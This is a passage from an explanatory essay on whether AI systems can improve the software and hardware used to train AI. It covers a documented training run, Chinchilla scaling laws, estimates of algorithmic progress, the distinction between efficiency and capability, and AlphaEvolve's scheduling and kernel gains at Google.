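# Whether AI systems can improve the systems that train AI, and how far current examples go

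## How a language model is trained, and where AI can step in

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train them with software that feeds a vast amount of text to a network of adjustable numbers and gradually changes the numbers until the network predicts the text well. The training stack is everything used in this process, including the chips, the low-level code that runs on them, the data, and the software that runs the job. AI systems now write or tune parts of this stack. When they succeed, the same model may become cheaper to train or run, or the laboratory's next model may be more capable, two effects that people often confuse.

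The larger claim that such improvements could far surpass what human designers achieve goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Good assumed that such a machine already existed, but today's systems do only parts of the design work, so his argument does not settle what they could lead to.

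### One training run from start to finish

Few laboratories publish what happens inside a training run. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence is an exception. Its K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models, along with their data, logs and intermediate versions. The leading companies disclose much less, but they follow the same broad steps to train their models.

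The largest of the six has 379 billion parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Most layers of the network hold 192 alternative blocks of parameters ("experts"), and a small router picks eight of them for each piece of text, so each prediction uses about 24 billion parameters.

Before the model processes any text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, here of 250,624 entries. The model takes a sequence of up to 8,192 tokens and, at each position, assigns every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything.

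The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over all positions. A model that gives equal probability to each of 250,624 tokens has a loss of about 12.4. Late in the first phase of its training, the K2 flagship averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent for the right token. When the team then changed the mix of texts, the loss averaged 1.10 over the first hundred steps and fell only to 0.98 by the end. Some texts are harder to predict than others, so the higher loss doesn't mean that the model got worse. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same body of text, and this also applies to reports that an AI system has lowered a loss.

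To reduce the loss, the training software works backwards through the network and computes a gradient: for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The optimizer turns gradients into new values. The K2 team used AdamW, a common choice, which keeps two running averages for every parameter, *m* for the gradient and *v* for its square. Leaving out small corrections, its rule is

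w ← w − η (m / √v + λw)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the change, and λ, the weight decay, pulls every weight gently towards zero. People fix settings like η and λ before the run and call them hyperparameters. The optimizer applied this rule once per batch of about 34 million tokens. The flagship went through 450,000 such steps and read 15.1 trillion tokens.

Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying large matrices. A small program called a kernel carries out a single operation, such as a matrix multiplication, directly on a chip. A compiler translates the engineers' description of the network into programs that the chip can run. Laboratories measure the total amount of arithmetic, called compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, two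 in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. For the K2 flagship, that gives 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team used Nvidia H200 graphics chips (GPUs), each of which can do at most about 10¹⁵ of these operations a second, so a single chip would need nearly seventy years.

A single server wouldn't have enough memory either. At four bytes each, the parameters alone take up about 1.5 terabytes, and a server with eight H200s has 1.1 terabytes. The team therefore split every layer across the eight chips of a server, and spread the parameters further across all the servers. A scheduler decides which job gets which machines and when. The team used Slurm, a standard scheduling program, which also handled jobs from other users of the same cluster.

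Runs of this length do not go smoothly. The software saved a copy of the model about every 250 steps, and a monitor checked the loss every half hour and restarted the run from a saved copy if the loss rose sharply. Forty times the run had to go back further than the latest copy, once by 4,217 steps, discarding about 140 billion tokens of training. Near step 200,520 of the first phase, the run resumed from the same copy more than forty times and kept failing in the same stretch, until a rollback to an earlier copy got it past that point. The team chose not to automate deeper rollbacks, so that repeated failures would bring in an engineer to decide how far back to go.

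All of this is pre-training, which gives the model most of its knowledge and takes most of the compute. In mid-training, the team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of more carefully chosen material and increased the length of text it can handle from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In post-training, the team made five copies of the model and gave each one reinforcement learning in a different field, such as web search or scientific reasoning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task in a simulated setting, a verifier scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. The team then merged the five copies into one, which took a few minutes. A last round of training on worked demonstrations filled the remaining gaps.

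Post-training can account for a tiny share of training tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, another openly documented family of models, used 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training, 150 billion in mid-training and 45 billion in post-training. But token counts understate the computation used in reinforcement learning, because the model must also generate all its failed attempts.

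Developers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The K2 team ran ten after each stage of mid-training, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Benchmarks are closer than the loss to what people want from a model, but they are coarser. A small model may fail all the hard tasks in a benchmark, which leaves researchers unable to tell which design is better. The loss changes at every training step, and researchers can fit formulas called scaling laws to predict it from model size, data and compute.

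Developers must choose how to divide training compute between model size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts this with recent practice, which uses hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. K2's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 680 tokens per parameter. Its developers used more training compute than the optimal ratio would require, but got a smaller model that takes less compute each time somebody uses it.

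### Eight places where an AI system can change the process

*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a workshop report by Helen Toner, Kendrea Beers and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research by the two main jobs in a laboratory. Engineers write code, fix bugs, build datasets and keep experiments running, while scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. The report found AI most useful for the engineers' work, above all coding. The list below mostly puts the engineers' work first.

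- Chip design: an AI system proposes circuits or layouts for the hardware. OpenAI (2026) credits its own models with speeding up parts of the design of Jalapeño, a chip that went from first design to tape-out, the hand-over for manufacture, in nine months.
- Kernels and compilers: an AI system rewrites low-level code so that the same arithmetic takes less time. Meta's KernelEvolve, which appears in the bibliography of *Experience Graphs* (2026), is an agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools) for writing kernels for different types of AI chip. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has done similar work for the Gemini models.
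- Scheduling: an AI system decides how jobs share the machines. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, describe language models that draw up the plan for splitting a model across chips, or the policy by which a cluster places its jobs.
- Architecture: an AI system rearranges the computations inside the network. The autoresearch project of Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, gives an agent the code of a small model to edit, architecture included.
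- Optimizer: an AI system changes the update rule or its settings. Autoresearch opens this code to the agent too, and a new learning rate is the simplest edit it could make.
- Data: an AI system writes, rewrites or filters the training text. The pipelines behind *K2-Horizon* produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pre-training.
- Post-training: an AI system builds the tasks and scores the answers. An employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that Toner and colleagues reported on that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, far more than he could have made himself.
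- Choice of experiments: an AI system decides what to try next and how much compute it deserves. Here the best-known example is still a goal: OpenAI wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

The evidence behind these entries is very uneven. OpenAI does not say how long Jalapeño would have taken without its models, and it also credits the speed to its engineers and its partner Broadcom. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed that the models had achieved "massive area reductions" in chip components that people had already optimized, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI partners with Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of AI hardware* (2025). That claim is more specific, but it still comes from the company. Jalapeño is also designed for inference, which means running finished models, rather than for training, as Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown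 AI chip* (2026) points out. The accelerator that an agent built in 80 hours in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) is for inference too. Cheaper inference helps training a little, since reinforcement learning and synthetic data both require a model to generate a lot of text. But neither chip is an example of AI designing the hardware that will be used to pre-train its successor.

For the software, Shen and colleagues find that most research is about building chips, kernels and compilers. Methods for running a cluster are only emerging, and the size of their reported gains depends on whether the researchers tested them in a simulator or on real machines. The survey finds almost nothing on saving and restoring training runs, the kind of problem that made the K2 engineers roll back forty times.

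One would most hope for new ideas in the architecture and optimizer, but the early evidence of them is modest. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can design better learning algorithms, cites a controlled comparison in which autoresearch's edits behaved largely as hyperparameter optimization. Although the agent was free to invent a new kind of network, it mostly searched for better settings for the existing one. Better settings are useful, but ordinary search programs can also find them without a language model.

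### Three meanings of "the AI improves its trainer"

People use this phrase, or something like it, for situations that have little in common.

People who say that AI improves AI sometimes mean that an AI tool edits part of the training stack. For example, an agent writes a faster kernel, an engineer checks it, and the next training run costs less. The agent's own model doesn't change, and it may be unrelated to the model being trained. An engineer with a good profiler might have found the same speedup.

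They can also mean that one model produces data or feedback for another. K2-Horizon's 10 trillion synthetic tokens are one example. Another is using a language model to judge the output of other models, filter training data or grade solutions, which is now routine according to Toner and colleagues. Such data and feedback affect what the successor learns and therefore what it can do, whereas a faster kernel only makes training cheaper. But repeatedly reusing generated data can cause degradation, which *AI4AI-Bench* lists among the limits on any loop of this kind.

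In the most ambitious sense of AI improving AI training, an agent runs the research: it picks a question, writes the code, launches the experiment, reads the result and decides what to do next. An agent may do all this well without improving how it works. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) argues that current systems make what they produce, such as a training program, more efficient, but not the research process behind it. Recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system is better at producing the next improvement, requires the process to improve too.

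A decision by the K2 team illustrates what such an agent would have to take over. Before the main run, the team had to choose between its planned batch size and one about half as large. Testing both at full size would have doubled the cost, so the team compared scaled-down versions on three small models, each at most an eighth as wide as the flagship. The smaller batch cut the training loss by 3 to 5 percent. On text held out from training, the loss fell by about 1 percent in one model and less than half a percent in another, and rose slightly in the third. The team halved the batch for the flagship anyway.

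## Cheaper training and a more capable successor

The K2 team's smaller batch lowered the loss slightly for the same compute. If that advantage held at full size, the team could instead have stopped the run a little early and reached the old loss for less money. Most improvements to training let a laboratory choose between training the same model for less money and keeping its budget the same, with the savings put into the successor, the next model it trains. How much better the successor becomes depends on the size of the saving and on whether the saving grows with the size of the run.

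Even a very large training speedup doesn't by itself make a model more capable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each new Claude model. Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sped up the code by a factor of about 52, but the small model still learns what it would have learned from the original code.

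### What 1 percent more compute buys

The best-known formula for turning compute into loss comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this scaling law to their final losses:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B scale these terms, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

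The team used its results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Only the last two terms can fall with more compute or better methods, and their sum, about 0.25, is the reducible loss.

To see how the reducible loss depends on compute, write the rule of thumb for training compute as C = 6ND. For a fixed C, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens, D = C/(6N). With this substitution the reducible loss depends on N alone, and it is lowest where aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ. At this best split, N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). Both terms, and therefore the whole reducible loss, shrink in proportion to

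C^(−ab/(a+b))

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the same derivation and adds that a and b are nearly equal in practice, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute.

With the original values, the exponent is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.15, so using 1 percent more compute lowers the reducible loss by about 0.15 percent. This would lower Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 by about 0.0004, which is far too little to show up on a benchmark. Doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by 10 percent, and halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

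These numbers depend on a fit that turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Part of the difference came from rounding. The original paper gave b as 0.28, but the fitted value was 0.2849, and even that small gap matters over a hundred billion tokens. The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The Chinchilla team confirmed this. The correction also resolved an inconsistency, since the first fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla was trained on about 20 and the team's two other methods also gave about 20.

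With the corrected values, the compute exponent is about −0.18, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute. The exponent varies with the data and the tokenizer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for Transformers, the standard architecture of language models, though theirs had at most 29 million parameters. So 1 percent more compute lowers the reducible loss by about 0.09 to 0.18 percent. The form of the law is also open to revision. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified version that cut the error of the farthest extrapolations to about a sixth in one test but barely reduced it in another.

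Better methods enter the formula through effective compute, which is computation measured by what it achieves. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the operations, it doubles the effective compute of every run that uses it. Google DeepMind credits AlphaEvolve with cutting Gemini's training time by 1 percent, which counts as about 1 percent more effective compute.

Small gains compound, so about 70 successive gains of 1 percent would double effective compute, and about 110 would triple it. This assumes that each gain still adds its full 1 percent on top of all the others, which is optimistic. When Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of past improvements, they measured a total gain of 7.9 times, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times. With the same shortfall, doubling effective compute would take a little over 100 gains of 1 percent.

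### How fast algorithms improve

Whether 70 or 100 small gains are a lot depends on how fast the field moves anyway. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They extended the formula by multiplying N and D by factors that grow with the year of publication, so that a newer model counts as if it had more parameters and more data, and fitted the result to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

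A later estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, and Google DeepMind starts from benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute brings, and b (unrelated to the exponent above) is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

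The range around this figure runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. Most of the uncertainty is in k. The Llama 2 models alone give a yearly factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20, a result the researchers distrust but had no strong reason to exclude. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

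At the central estimate of a sixfold gain per year, a year of algorithmic progress equals about 180 successive gains of 1 percent, or one every two days. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year from all causes, including larger budgets. A 1 percent increase in effective compute adds 0.168 × ln 1.01, or about 0.0017 units, which brings the next model forward by about a day. A tenfold increase would bring it forward by about eight months.

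Other estimates don't narrow the range much. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites figures from 3 to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, and adds that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute.

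*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) assigns a much smaller role to algorithms. Over the period it covers, compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while the algorithmic improvements that all developers share added a factor of only 7.5. However, methods particular to one developer changed the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. Part of the progress may therefore take place inside companies and not appear in a trend based on shared methods.

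The idea of a single yearly rate also has a problem, because the rate depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts layers, like those of the K2 flagship. Every model in the series is twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers from the same time, so the yearly rate of progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, an older architecture whose disadvantage grows with compute, the efficiency of the same series rises by about 63 percent a year. That increase comes entirely from larger training runs, since no new technique is introduced between one model and the next.

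### Constant gains, changed exponents and new abilities

The difference between these two rates depends on whether a saving changes with scale. Suppose an old design trains on C operations and a new one reaches the same loss with fewer. The ratio between the two amounts is the new design's compute-equivalent gain, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a function of C. If the ratio is the same for every C, the gain is constant. A kernel that does the same arithmetic in 1 percent less time comes close to this, provided it takes up the same share of the work in large and small runs. If the ratio changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent. The clearest case is a design whose loss falls with a steeper exponent as compute grows.

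The table compares the two using invented numbers. The old design has a compute exponent of 0.15. One new design has the same exponent but needs half the compute. The other has an exponent of 0.18 and no advantage at the smallest scale. The losses are relative to the old design's reducible loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, old design | Loss, constant gain | Loss, changed exponent | Saving, constant gain | Saving, changed exponent |
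|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.000 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 2× | none |
| 10²¹ | 0.355 | 0.320 | 0.288 | 2× | 3.2× |
| 10²⁴ | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.083 | 2× | 10× |
| 10²⁷ | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 2× | 32× |

A team that tests both new designs at 10¹⁸ FLOP would choose the one with the constant gain and probably drop the other. The two designs perform equally well at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10²⁴, roughly the scale of the K2 flagship, the design with the changed exponent saves a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design could even do worse than the old one in small tests and still do better at full size. They attribute most of the historical gains they could account for to scale-dependent changes, but at large scales this relies on extrapolation.

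Hoffmann and colleagues hoped that future methods would raise the exponents in their formula, a and b. For comparison, they cited theoretical results for simpler settings in which both exponents would be one half. At that value, the compute exponent would be 0.25, and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 90. Faster kernels cannot have this effect, however many there are, because a constant gain does not change the exponents.

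A loss curve can't capture some improvements. A model is qualitatively more capable than an older design if it can do a kind of task that the older design cannot do at any affordable budget. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) notes that Google's BERT, released in October 2018, set records on eleven language-understanding tasks but could not write a coherent paragraph. BERT was built for reading, and developers had to adapt it to each task separately. More compute for the same design would presumably have only improved its reading. The paper identifies at least four changes in the field's dominant approach between BERT and the agents of 2026, including the shifts to instruction tuning and to reasoning models that use tools.

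The definition includes a budget because almost any design might manage almost anything with unlimited compute, and the test would then not distinguish between designs. "Kind of task" is harder to define. Writing paragraphs is clearly a different kind of task from classifying them, but it is much less clear whether a ten-hour programming job is a different kind of task from a one-hour job. People who disagree about how far AI has advanced often disagree about this.

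The loss doesn't measure such changes well. Instruction tuning makes a model far more useful without making pre-training more efficient, so Gundlach and colleagues leave it out of their accounts. Even within pre-training, abilities may not improve smoothly as the loss falls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, as a separate phenomenon at the limits of the scaling laws.

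### When a saving turns into capability

DeepMind could have used the Chinchilla discovery to match its earlier model, Gopher, with less compute, but it trained a better model with about the same compute instead. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times the data. By the corrected formula, this lowers the reducible loss from 0.18 to 0.16. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher, and its smaller size also made it cheaper to run. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the new way of dividing a compute budget between model size and data reaches the same loss with two to four times less compute, depending on the scale of the model.

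If a laboratory makes this choice every time, efficiency gains can keep raising capability for years on a flat budget. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) models a constant supply of physical resources whose efficiency keeps doubling. Without any doublings, ten years of those resources provide ten years' worth of compute at today's rate. If efficiency doubles every two years, they provide about 90 years' worth. If it doubles every 16 months, the historical rate the paper takes from image recognition research, they provide about 350. The argument depends on continued doublings, since a single gain of 1 percent raises the total only from 10 years' worth to 10.1.

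Faster inference is another route to a more capable model because it makes reinforcement learning cheaper. Suppose that generating the model's attempts accounts for 70 percent of the cost of a training step, and a new kernel doubles the speed of generation. The step then costs 0.35 + 0.30, or 65 percent, of what it did before, so the same budget pays for about one and a half times as many steps. (These numbers are invented, and the real share varies between setups.) Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law includes only parameters and pre-training tokens, so it cannot be used to predict how much the extra steps would improve the model.

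The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists methods that use more compute when a model answers as a further way to raise its capability after training. These methods become more practical as inference gets cheaper. A faster kernel may also help the laboratory teach a model things it would otherwise have left out for lack of budget. But the kernel only frees up budget for the extra training, and somebody still has to supply tasks from which the model can learn something new.

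Large savings may also cross a threshold that small ones don't. If a task requires a model that costs five times the largest budget anyone has, a tenfold saving would make the model affordable, but a 1 percent saving would not. Benchmark scores can make such a step look even more abrupt. In the model of Ho, Denain and colleagues, a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero while the tasks are too hard, then climbing steeply and leveling off near 100 percent. On a hypothetical benchmark with a steep curve, a tenfold gain in effective compute could lift a score from 8.3 to 67 percent, while a 1 percent gain would lift it to 8.4 percent.

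By the definition above, the tenfold saving can make the successor qualitatively more capable if "affordable" refers to this year's budgets. But the safety report says training compute grows fivefold a year, and at that rate a laboratory with the old design would reach the same point about 17 months later. A constant gain lets a laboratory reach a threshold sooner, which may be all that matters to anyone who would otherwise have to wait. A laboratory that never invented a successor to BERT's design, however, would need a new design as well as a larger budget.

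### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Some people would conclude from these cases that there is no real distinction between cheaper training and a more capable successor, because almost any advance has an equivalent in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that even the move to reasoning models, which looks like a new kind of ability, was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it made inference much more expensive. And if frontier progress comes mostly from larger runs, as the "Secret Sauce" study found, then a better model depends mainly on cheaper compute.

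In a related argument, Anthropic says that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart and that "most progress is incremental" in between. People scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On this view, a laboratory builds a successor from the kind of small gains that AI systems are now good at finding.

The argument holds for a lot of ordinary progress, but it is wrong to treat a compute equivalent as a way to build the same model. The claim that reasoning models are worth a tenfold increase in compute rests on comparing their results on certain benchmarks with those of larger conventional models. Ten times the compute might not have produced a model that works through a problem in the same way, and the factor may differ on other tasks.

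In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, raises a similar objection to economic models of AI research. Many of these models count research labor in units of efficiency, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers that implausible. The same objection applies to running ever more copies of a weak model.

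His own model therefore separates two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all, and efficiency is how much research output a unit of compute supplies on those tasks. Because the tasks complement each other, the ones that only people can do hold back the rest. With a given number of human researchers and unlimited AI labor, research output cannot exceed

(1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

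times what the people would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily one kind of task can stand in for another, and Tadepalli's baseline for it is 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling is about six times the human output, however cheap the AI becomes. If it can do 90 percent, the ceiling is above 360. The exact figures depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well, but for any σ between 0 and 1 there is a limit that efficiency alone cannot pass.

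Tadepalli does concede part of the opposing argument. Within a single task, his model treats quality and cost as interchangeable, so an AI that does a task brilliantly counts the same as one that does it adequately at a low cost. An AI that became better than any human at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient at that task. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose work he builds on, count greater competence at an existing task as capability, which is closer to the everyday meaning of the word. A faster kernel is an efficiency gain by either definition.

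Even if the distinction were only one of degree, it would still help predict how large an effect is and whether it will recur. A constant gain of 1 percent lowers the reducible loss by about 0.15 percent, equivalent to a day of progress at the frontier. Later models keep the benefit as long as they use the same code, but it doesn't grow, and engineers cannot obtain it twice. To sustain even the central estimate of sixfold yearly progress with such gains, they would need about 180 new ones every year, each from code that the previous gains had already improved. A better exponent, in contrast, saves a larger multiple of compute each time the budget grows. In the invented example, a laboratory that moved from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP would increase its saving from 10 times to 32 times without a new idea.

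## AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

The 1 percent saving in Gemini's training time came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which Google's language models repeatedly rewrite a program and an automatic test scores each version. This is one of the few cases where a company has described in some detail how its models helped train later ones. Most of that detail is in the developers' white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025).

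### How the search works

The user supplies a starting program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The program has to run, but it can be very crude. The user also writes the evaluator, a function that runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. The evaluator is usually simple for a mathematical problem, but for other problems it may have to train and test a neural network.

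AlphaEvolve then repeats the same steps, with many rounds running at once:

1. The software picks an earlier program from a database as the parent, and a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with instructions and any background the user wants to add, such as equations or a research paper.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the parent. Each edit quotes a passage of the code and gives its replacement.
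4. The software applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and later rounds can build on them.

The white paper illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains a version with 86.2 percent accuracy and an older one with 79.6 percent. The model suggests six network blocks instead of three, and replacing the optimizer Adam with AdamW, which the K2 team also used. The white paper gives no score for the new version, but the example shows that AlphaEvolve can edit an architecture or an optimizer if the evaluator can score the result.

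The developers used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near copies of one program, so it uses two techniques from older work on evolutionary search. Island models let several populations develop mostly separately, and MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each type, even if another type scores higher. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, gives program length and complexity as examples of traits that distinguish the types.

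To save computation, the evaluator can start with a small, easy test and run harder tests only on candidates that pass. A search needs only thousands of proposals, so AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computation to evaluate a single candidate. FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, needed millions of proposals and a test that took at most 20 minutes on one processor. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls the reduction in the number of proposals "remarkable and unexpected" and says he would like to know how the developers achieved it.

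Still, 100 hours is very little compared with a full training run, which for the K2 flagship would have taken more than 600,000 hours on a single chip. AlphaEvolve therefore cannot test an idea for a new architecture by training a full-sized model with it, which takes far more compute than timing a kernel.

### Which parts of the method matter

The developers also ran ablations, experiments in which they removed one part of the system at a time to see how much worse it did. One test problem was to find ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which is to arrange as many equal spheres as possible so that they all touch a central one.

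On the matrix problem, the developers tried five reduced versions:

- The models always received the original program and could not build on improved ones.
- The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- The models could not rewrite their own instructions, which the full system stores and improves in a separate database.
- AlphaEvolve could change only one function, the loss function, instead of the whole file.
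- A single small model replaced the mixture of small and large ones.

All five ablated versions did significantly worse than the full system. On the kissing number problem, the developers tested only the first two, with the same outcome. They averaged the results over three runs with different random starting points, which isn't many for a search that depends so much on chance. They didn't report ablations on any of Google's engineering problems, and a search without some of the system's parts might have found an equally good rule for a kernel.

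### Fitting jobs onto Google's machines

The first of the four engineering problems concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Each job uses some of a machine's processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processors are idle, no further job fits and those processors stay idle.

Borg gives every suitable machine a score and sends the job to the machine with the highest one, although it also takes other goals into account. AlphaEvolve started from the scoring rule that Google was already using and arrived at this one:

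score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms add up to 2 if c and m are equal, and to more than 2 otherwise. The rule therefore favors machines on which the job would take the same share of both resources.

A job might need 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5, and the score is −3. On a machine with 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free, c is 0.1 and m is 0.8, and the score is about −9. Borg would choose the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 18 processors but only 2 gigabytes of memory free.

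The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that used records of past jobs and machines. The team then tested the rule on more recent records that AlphaEvolve had not used. A bad rule could have wasted capacity but not sent a job to an unsuitable machine, because Borg excludes those machines beforehand. After Google introduced the rule everywhere, its measurements matched the simulator's results. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise go to waste. The team had also considered a scheduler based on deep reinforcement learning, but AlphaEvolve's rule performed better, and engineers can read and debug it.

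Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had by then been in use for more than a year. This result has the strongest evidence of the four, since Google checked it in a simulator, on new data and in daily operation. But it is not mainly about training AI, because the 0.7 percent refers to all of Google's computing, and neither the announcement nor the white paper attributes a specific share of it to Gemini.

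### The kernel behind the 1 percent

A chip multiplies two large matrices by cutting them into tiles, multiplying the tiles and adding up the results. Large tiles require fewer transfers to and from slow memory, but they may not fit into the chip's fast memory. With small tiles, the chip may spend much of its time waiting for data. The best tile size depends on the chip, the operations before and after the multiplication, and the shapes of the matrices.

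Engineers can have a program search for the best tile size, but they have to repeat the search whenever the input shapes change. They can instead write a rule that chooses a size for any shape, which takes a lot of expertise. Google's engineers had such a rule for an important kernel used to train Gemini, and AlphaEvolve rewrote it.

The team automatically collected the matrix shapes that people at Google used with the kernel. AlphaEvolve worked with half of them, and the team kept the other half for a final test. The evaluator measured how long the kernel took on real Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. With the new rule, the kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues don't say how close the new rule comes to searching for the best tile size for each shape separately.

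The new rule also saved engineering time, although Google's two accounts disagree on how much. The white paper reports a reduction from several months to days, and the announcement reports one from weeks to days. Both compare the engineers' working time with the running time of automated experiments, and neither states how long people needed to set up those experiments.

A 23 percent speedup saved only 1 percent overall because the kernel accounts for a small part of the training time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, describes the relation. If a part of a program takes up a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the fraction of the total time saved is

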